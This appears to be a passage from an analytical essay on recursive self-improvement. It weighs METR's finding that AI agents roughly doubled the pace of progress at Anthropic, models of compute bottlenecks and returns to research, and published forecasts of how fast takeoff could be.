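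Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the fourth premise, but outsiders can't check it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to calculate r.

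The assessment had some other limits. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the benchmark result. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which matters because so much depends on its judgement.

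Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speedup for the year, only 1.15 to 1.3 times, though Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5 times in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

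### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

The acceleration might have little to do with AI agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compares METR's result with an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year.

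nostalgebraist argues that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which is visible even in the public scores. If AI agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as it did before reasoning models. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving more than a year after OpenAI's.

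METR's numbers give this some support. The speedup drops from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had been slow before and then caught up. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

But Anthropic was using reinforcement learning before late 2025. Kaplan credits it with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained 10 points on Anthropic's index in the eight months to February 2025, or about 15 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend since the acceleration at 29 points a year, so Anthropic was already using the method when progress was about half as fast. nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic had not yet used it on a large enough scale.

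dprkay redrew METR's graph and found another pattern that fits quite well. Scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. In this reading, some of the apparent acceleration came from a bigger family of models. Dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the trend.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the speedup came from AI agents. METR attributes most of it to agents, but its reasons are in the redacted material. METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right if reinforcement learning started the speedup and agents have since kept it going.

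### What a twofold speedup would mean for compute

If METR is right about the cause, researchers at Anthropic must be getting far more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra first separates software from hardware, because only the efficiency gains have sped up. If those gains used to supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, they have to come 2.5 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they supplied half, they have to come three times as fast. To allow for doubt about METR's figures and about the role of AI, she uses a speedup of two to three times.

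Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Research input then rises with the square root of labour, so raising it two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Her final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report around twelvefold.

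Ten times as much labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Cotra thinks that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring, however many people it added. In the research equation, λ accounts for the work that people duplicate when more of them are added, and making each researcher ten times as fast doesn't cause that duplication.

A separate calculation by Kwa (2026), also of METR, gives a lower bound. It starts from Anthropic's statement that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

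Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speedup in progress rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, some of which he has seen economists endorse. Labour at Anthropic grew much faster than before, while compute growth did not speed up. If researchers could achieve nothing without more experiments, as a σ of zero implies, progress would not have accelerated.

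The result is consistent with a weaker bottleneck, which Davidson always found more plausible. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs are weighted equally, twelve times as much labour raises research input 1.85-fold. If research input determines how fast efficiency improves, overall progress would be 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, within METR's range of uncertainty. But even unlimited labour could at most double research input in that case, so Anthropic would already have most of the speedup it could ever get from AI researchers on those chips.

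Anthropic's compute also kept growing, and METR found only that the growth had not sped up. Nobody has yet observed AI-assisted research on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson also notes that the speedup doesn't show what would happen to scale-dependent gains if training runs stopped growing, though he counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as some evidence that this dependence on scale isn't a serious obstacle.

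Davidson thinks that anyone who doubts the role of AI agents still has to explain why progress sped up. If labour didn't cause it, then the same amount of research must be producing more progress than before, which also strengthens the feedback loop. This argument applies to the industry's acceleration in 2024, but not to Anthropic's if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI had already used. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

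### Measuring the agents' work

Measurements of what AI agents do in research give more direct evidence. In September, OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks agent use, researchers' time, lines of code, experiments and scores on a capability index. One result, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), is that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours.

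Researchers probably delegate the tasks they expect agents to handle well, so the success rate across all work of that length may be lower. Counts of completed tasks, lines of code and experiments only measure activity. A laboratory that runs three times as many experiments may be using three times as much compute, in which case the increase would not show whether labour can replace compute.

A more informative measure would be how much researchers learn from each unit of experiment compute. If AI chose better experiments, for example, researchers might learn twice as much from the same compute.

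If experiments were the only scarce input, that would be like doubling the number of chips for research. At an r of 1, a company needs ten times the research input to keep pace through a tenfold gain, or more than three such doublings.

A single tenfold gain would only postpone a compute bottleneck. To overcome the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments as further gains became harder to find. Testing whether it does would require some runs large enough to reveal effects that small experiments miss.

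## How takeoff estimates change with the supply of gains

The fifth premise is that tenfold gains would make takeoff fast. Whether they would depends on how many there are and how quickly they follow one another. A single tenfold gain moves most dates by less than a year, but a long series of them at ever shorter intervals could compress a decade of progress into a year or two.

### What one tenfold gain is worth

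In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software has improved threefold. Taking the lower figure for compute, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes

log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months. If a developer found an extra tenfold gain today, it could train the model it would otherwise have trained in 11 months, and every later model would come 11 months early as well. Effective compute would go on growing 12-fold a year, because a one-off gain does nothing to make the next one easier to find.

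A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency may not shorten takeoff. At 12-fold a year, the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's best guess take 3.7 years. If the gain comes before takeoff begins, takeoff starts and ends 11 months sooner but still lasts 3.7 years. If it comes during takeoff, takeoff lasts 2.8 years.

A tenfold gain also saves less time when progress is already fast. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, effective compute grows 40-fold a year and the gain saves seven and a half months. If training compute stopped growing while software kept improving threefold a year, the same gain would save just over two years.

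### When each gain adds researchers

A software intelligence explosion requires later gains to come faster than earlier ones. In their analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson distinguish this acceleration from the one-time speedup a company gets when it can first run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

A simple example leaves out the one-time speedup. Suppose AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed, and research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. Suppose also that doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress, so that λ in the research equation is 1. After a tenfold gain, keeping the same pace takes 10^(1/r) times as much research, and the company has ten times as much. Each gain therefore takes

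10^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a gain that took 12 months.

| r | First gain | Next gain | The one after | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.8 months | 1.2 months | 17 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 21 months | 38 months | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 120 months | 1,200 months | 111 years |

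At r = 2, the times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of gains would take only 17.5 months in total. That is physically impossible, so the times would have to stop shrinking this quickly before then. At r = 0.5, most people alive for the first gain would not live to see the third. Most published estimates of r lie between these two values, but three gains would still take about two years at r = 1.25 and six at r = 0.8.

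The estimates also depend on the other assumptions. If λ is 0.5, the times at r = 2 become 12, 6.7 and 3.8 months, so progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If σ is 1 and experiments matter as much as researchers, each gain takes 12 months even at r = 2.

A burst of progress can also happen without any acceleration. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast at the outset, but r is only 0.5. The three tenfold gains then take 1.2, 12 and 120 months. The company gets a hundredfold improvement in little more than a year, then waits ten years for the next tenfold gain. An outside observer could easily mistake the first few months for an explosion.

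### Ceilings and falling returns

Software efficiency can't improve forever. In the fast case (r = 2), a ceiling three tenfold gains away would end the explosion after 17 months, at 1,000 times the starting efficiency, while a ceiling six gains away would end it after 17.5 months, at a million times. Forethought's range for the remaining improvement, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, therefore adds a lot of uncertainty about what AI could do at the end of such an explosion but very little about when it would end. If only one tenfold gain remained, the whole explosion would amount to 11 months of ordinary progress.

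Returns seem more likely to get worse gradually. Suppose r is 2 between the first and second gains, then falls to 1.5, 1, 0.75 and finally 0.5. The gains take 12, 3.8, 1.8, 1.8, 3.8 and 38 months. Progress speeds up until r reaches 1 and slows after that, but the company still makes five tenfold gains in under two years. A forecaster who expects returns to fall can still expect a fast takeoff, as long as r starts well above 1 and doesn't fall too soon.

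Cunningham and colleagues describe one way the supply of gains could fall early. They expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which would produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 1,000 reduces the total from 100 units to about 50, so the overall gain is only twofold. They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures.

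They also cite a test that METR published in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, on a task that dozens of people had already worked on. Still, it doesn't fit the example above, which assumes that ten times the research always gives ten times the progress.

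Training time is a more basic limit. In the example, the third gain at r = 2 arrives in 1.2 months, while the largest training runs last three or four. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. That works, but the part of a gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. A developer could use half of a tenfold gain (on a logarithmic scale) to cut a three-month run to about one month, which would leave a 3.2-fold increase in effective compute for improving the model.

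In practice, hardware wouldn't stay fixed either. If software stopped improving, fourfold yearly growth in training compute would still increase effective compute tenfold every 20 months.

### Five forecasts

Forecasters have treated the supply of gains in different ways. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy and Forethought's 2025 simulations both calculate it from a research equation. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, instead estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a larger model, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's newest results. Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether progress would accelerate, not when.

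| Forecast | Source of the gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Research equation, with growing compute | Takeoff lasts about 3 years (80% range 0.8 to 12.5) |
| Forethought, 2025 | Research equation, fixed compute, returns that worsen near a limit | About a 60% chance of over three years' progress in under one |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Judgement of how long humans would need, fixed compute | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence (80% range 3 months to over 70 years) |
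| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Measured growth rates | No self-sustaining acceleration yet |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Simulations that match METR's speedup at Anthropic | 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |

In Davidson's simple version, takeoff takes eight years with human researchers alone. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens that to about 12 years, and including AI's help with research and the wider economy shortens it to five. When he samples many combinations of assumptions, the median falls to three years, partly because the distance is shorter in cases where human-level AI is easy to build.

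In most of the takeoffs that last less than a year in Davidson's model, the distance is short and companies cross it by quickly devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Some also start with AI already doing much of the research. These fast takeoffs don't depend mainly on a rich supply of software gains. Davidson's own estimates, which allow for factors the model leaves out, span a wider range than its results. He gives a median of three years, a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

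Forethought's simulations are closer to the example above. They vary how much automation initially speeds up research, the returns to research, and the distance to the limit. Davidson and his co-author estimate only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in less than a year. At a 12-fold gain per year, three years of progress is a little over three tenfold gains, and ten years is nearly eleven. They therefore consider a short series of gains likely and a very long one unlikely.

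For the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years each step would take people working without AI or more training compute, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. The forecast has no research equation.

| Starting point | Human-only time to the next stage | AI speedup at the start | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best coder | 4 years | 5× | 10 months |
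| AI that matches the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25× | 9 months |
| AI far better than any AI researcher | 95 years | 250× | 5 months |

Their simulation raises the speedup gradually within each stage and samples wide ranges. Its median dates are four to five months apart. Takeoff is fast because the speedup grows five- to tenfold from one stage to the next, while the work grows only about fivefold. If the work grew tenfold each time, to 40 and then 400 years, the times in the last column would add up to four years instead of two.

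These guesses are extremely uncertain. The 80% interval for the final step runs from 2.4 to one million years of human work. Even if AI sped up research 2,000-fold, a million years of work would take 500 years, which is why the forecast's upper range extends beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, which would move takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their preliminary figure in July 2026 was 75%.

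The AI Futures model has changed a lot in a year, often for reasons unrelated to efficiency gains. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and a lower estimate of how long those tasks need to be for full automation. By August the group was looking for alternatives to this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does.

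METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the estimates much more. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They kept only the simulated futures that reach such a speedup by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for AI researchers that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best humans is February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speedup in May 2026 gives a later date, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the futures that remain. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all now expect the milestone in 2027.

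Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. A result that unlikely suggests either a serious error in the model or an error in the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement is equally suspect, because the 1.7 figure depends on METR's disputed attribution of most of the speedup to AI. If that attribution is wrong, the filter has selected the wrong futures.

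### How much research a gain buys

In the simple example, a tenfold gain brings ten times as much research, an assumption that can be checked with the main model of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so a tenfold gain adds about 15 points. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have both grown roughly threefold a year. At that value, progress accelerates by itself only if those 15 points bring ten times as much research, or about 15% more for each point.

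Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points is only 9% a point. At that rate, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency brings 3.7 times as much research, and successive tenfold gains take 12, 33 and 90 months.

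The result depends heavily on the measured rate of software progress.

| Yearly software progress | r | Extra research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3× | 1 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right and research input still grew only threefold, the estimated 9% is enough for a mild acceleration, with successive tenfold gains taking 12, 10 and 8 months. At the lowest rate in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the MIT study for small training runs, 9% would be far too little for gains to accelerate.

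Research input may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out of research input because they don't know how much companies spend on it. Including it would lower r for recent progress.

However, each point probably adds more research than it used to. Cotra's calculation implies that AI has raised research input at Anthropic two- to threefold. If that increase was spread evenly over the roughly 29 points that the company's models gained in a year, each point added only 2% to 4%. If nearly all of it came in the last three months, each point in that period added 10% to 16%, which is close to or above the threshold. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses its own version of the index. Lifland and colleagues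 also conclude that the effect per point must have been rising. If that rise continues in a straight line, they project that AI will surpass the best human researchers in July or December 2027, depending on how much automation they assume there was a year ago.

### The case for doubt and the case for an explosion

In a debate on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises his estimate as around 20% before 2029. Erdil says an explosion would require a feedback loop that lasts for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI did not make. He thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that this would happen.

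This position is strong because the evidence covers so little of the range. METR measured one doubling in the pace of progress, at one company, while that company's compute was still growing. An explosion of the size Erdil describes requires r to stay above 1 through perhaps six tenfold gains, with a fixed supply of chips. The calculations above show that r could easily fall below 1 before then, for example if AI improved only some parts of training.

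Cunningham and colleagues add that an explosion could happen but be limited to some kinds of work. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Efficiency measured on coding and mathematics would then rise sharply with little effect on the rest of the economy. That might not be a fast takeoff on Davidson's definition, which counts all cognitive tasks.

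Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His earlier interview with Patel, alongside Tamay Besiroglu, has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", so he seems to expect it sooner now as well. A 10% to 20% chance of an explosion by 2029 is large given that median, which suggests he sees an explosion as one of the main ways full automation could arrive much earlier than he forecasts.

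Ryan Greenblatt is much more confident about what happens after full automation. His 2025 median is six orders of magnitude in the first year, which means he gives even odds of a millionfold gain or more if the company goes as fast as it can. In the simple example, a millionfold gain within a year at r = 2 would require the first tenfold gain to take about eight months, and the other five would follow within four months. At r = 1.25, the first would have to take under five months. At r = 1, the company would need a tenfold gain every two months.

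If algorithmic efficiency now improves tenfold every year, as Ho estimates, these figures require research to start 1.5, 2.5 and 6 times as fast as today. Those speedups are not outlandish if a much larger number of AI researchers replaces a few thousand human ones and experiments don't hold them back. If efficiency now improves threefold a year instead, the required speedups are about twice as large.

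Greenblatt estimates that the extra copies and speed from a tenfold increase in effective compute multiply the amount of work done by about 3.75. That is almost the same as the 3.7 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and on its own it would not sustain an explosion at r = 1. But he also expects each copy to be much better at the work. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that new abilities may have mattered more than efficiency in the past. If so, calculations that count only the number and speed of AI researchers are too pessimistic.

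Greenblatt reached this view without assuming that progress was already exploding. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged that AI was improving perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate on METR's measure of task length, and noted that several much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, puts the odds of an early explosion above 50%, higher than Erdil does. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Cotra writes that extending the recent acceleration gives superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive.

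As recently as early 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now expects it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he attributes the change partly to how fast AI has improved at work that a computer can check, and to what that implies for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about narrow progress. Patel's conclusion holds if AI research is mostly like mathematics, with clear signs of success, but not if choosing what to investigate takes judgement that nobody can score.

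Forecasts of whether AI research will be automated differ from forecasts of how much faster AI progress will get. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. That would raise growth from 12-fold a year to about 1,700-fold, or more than three tenfold gains a year. They also cite a May 2026 prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the experts' could both be well calibrated if automation is likely and gains then become hard to find.
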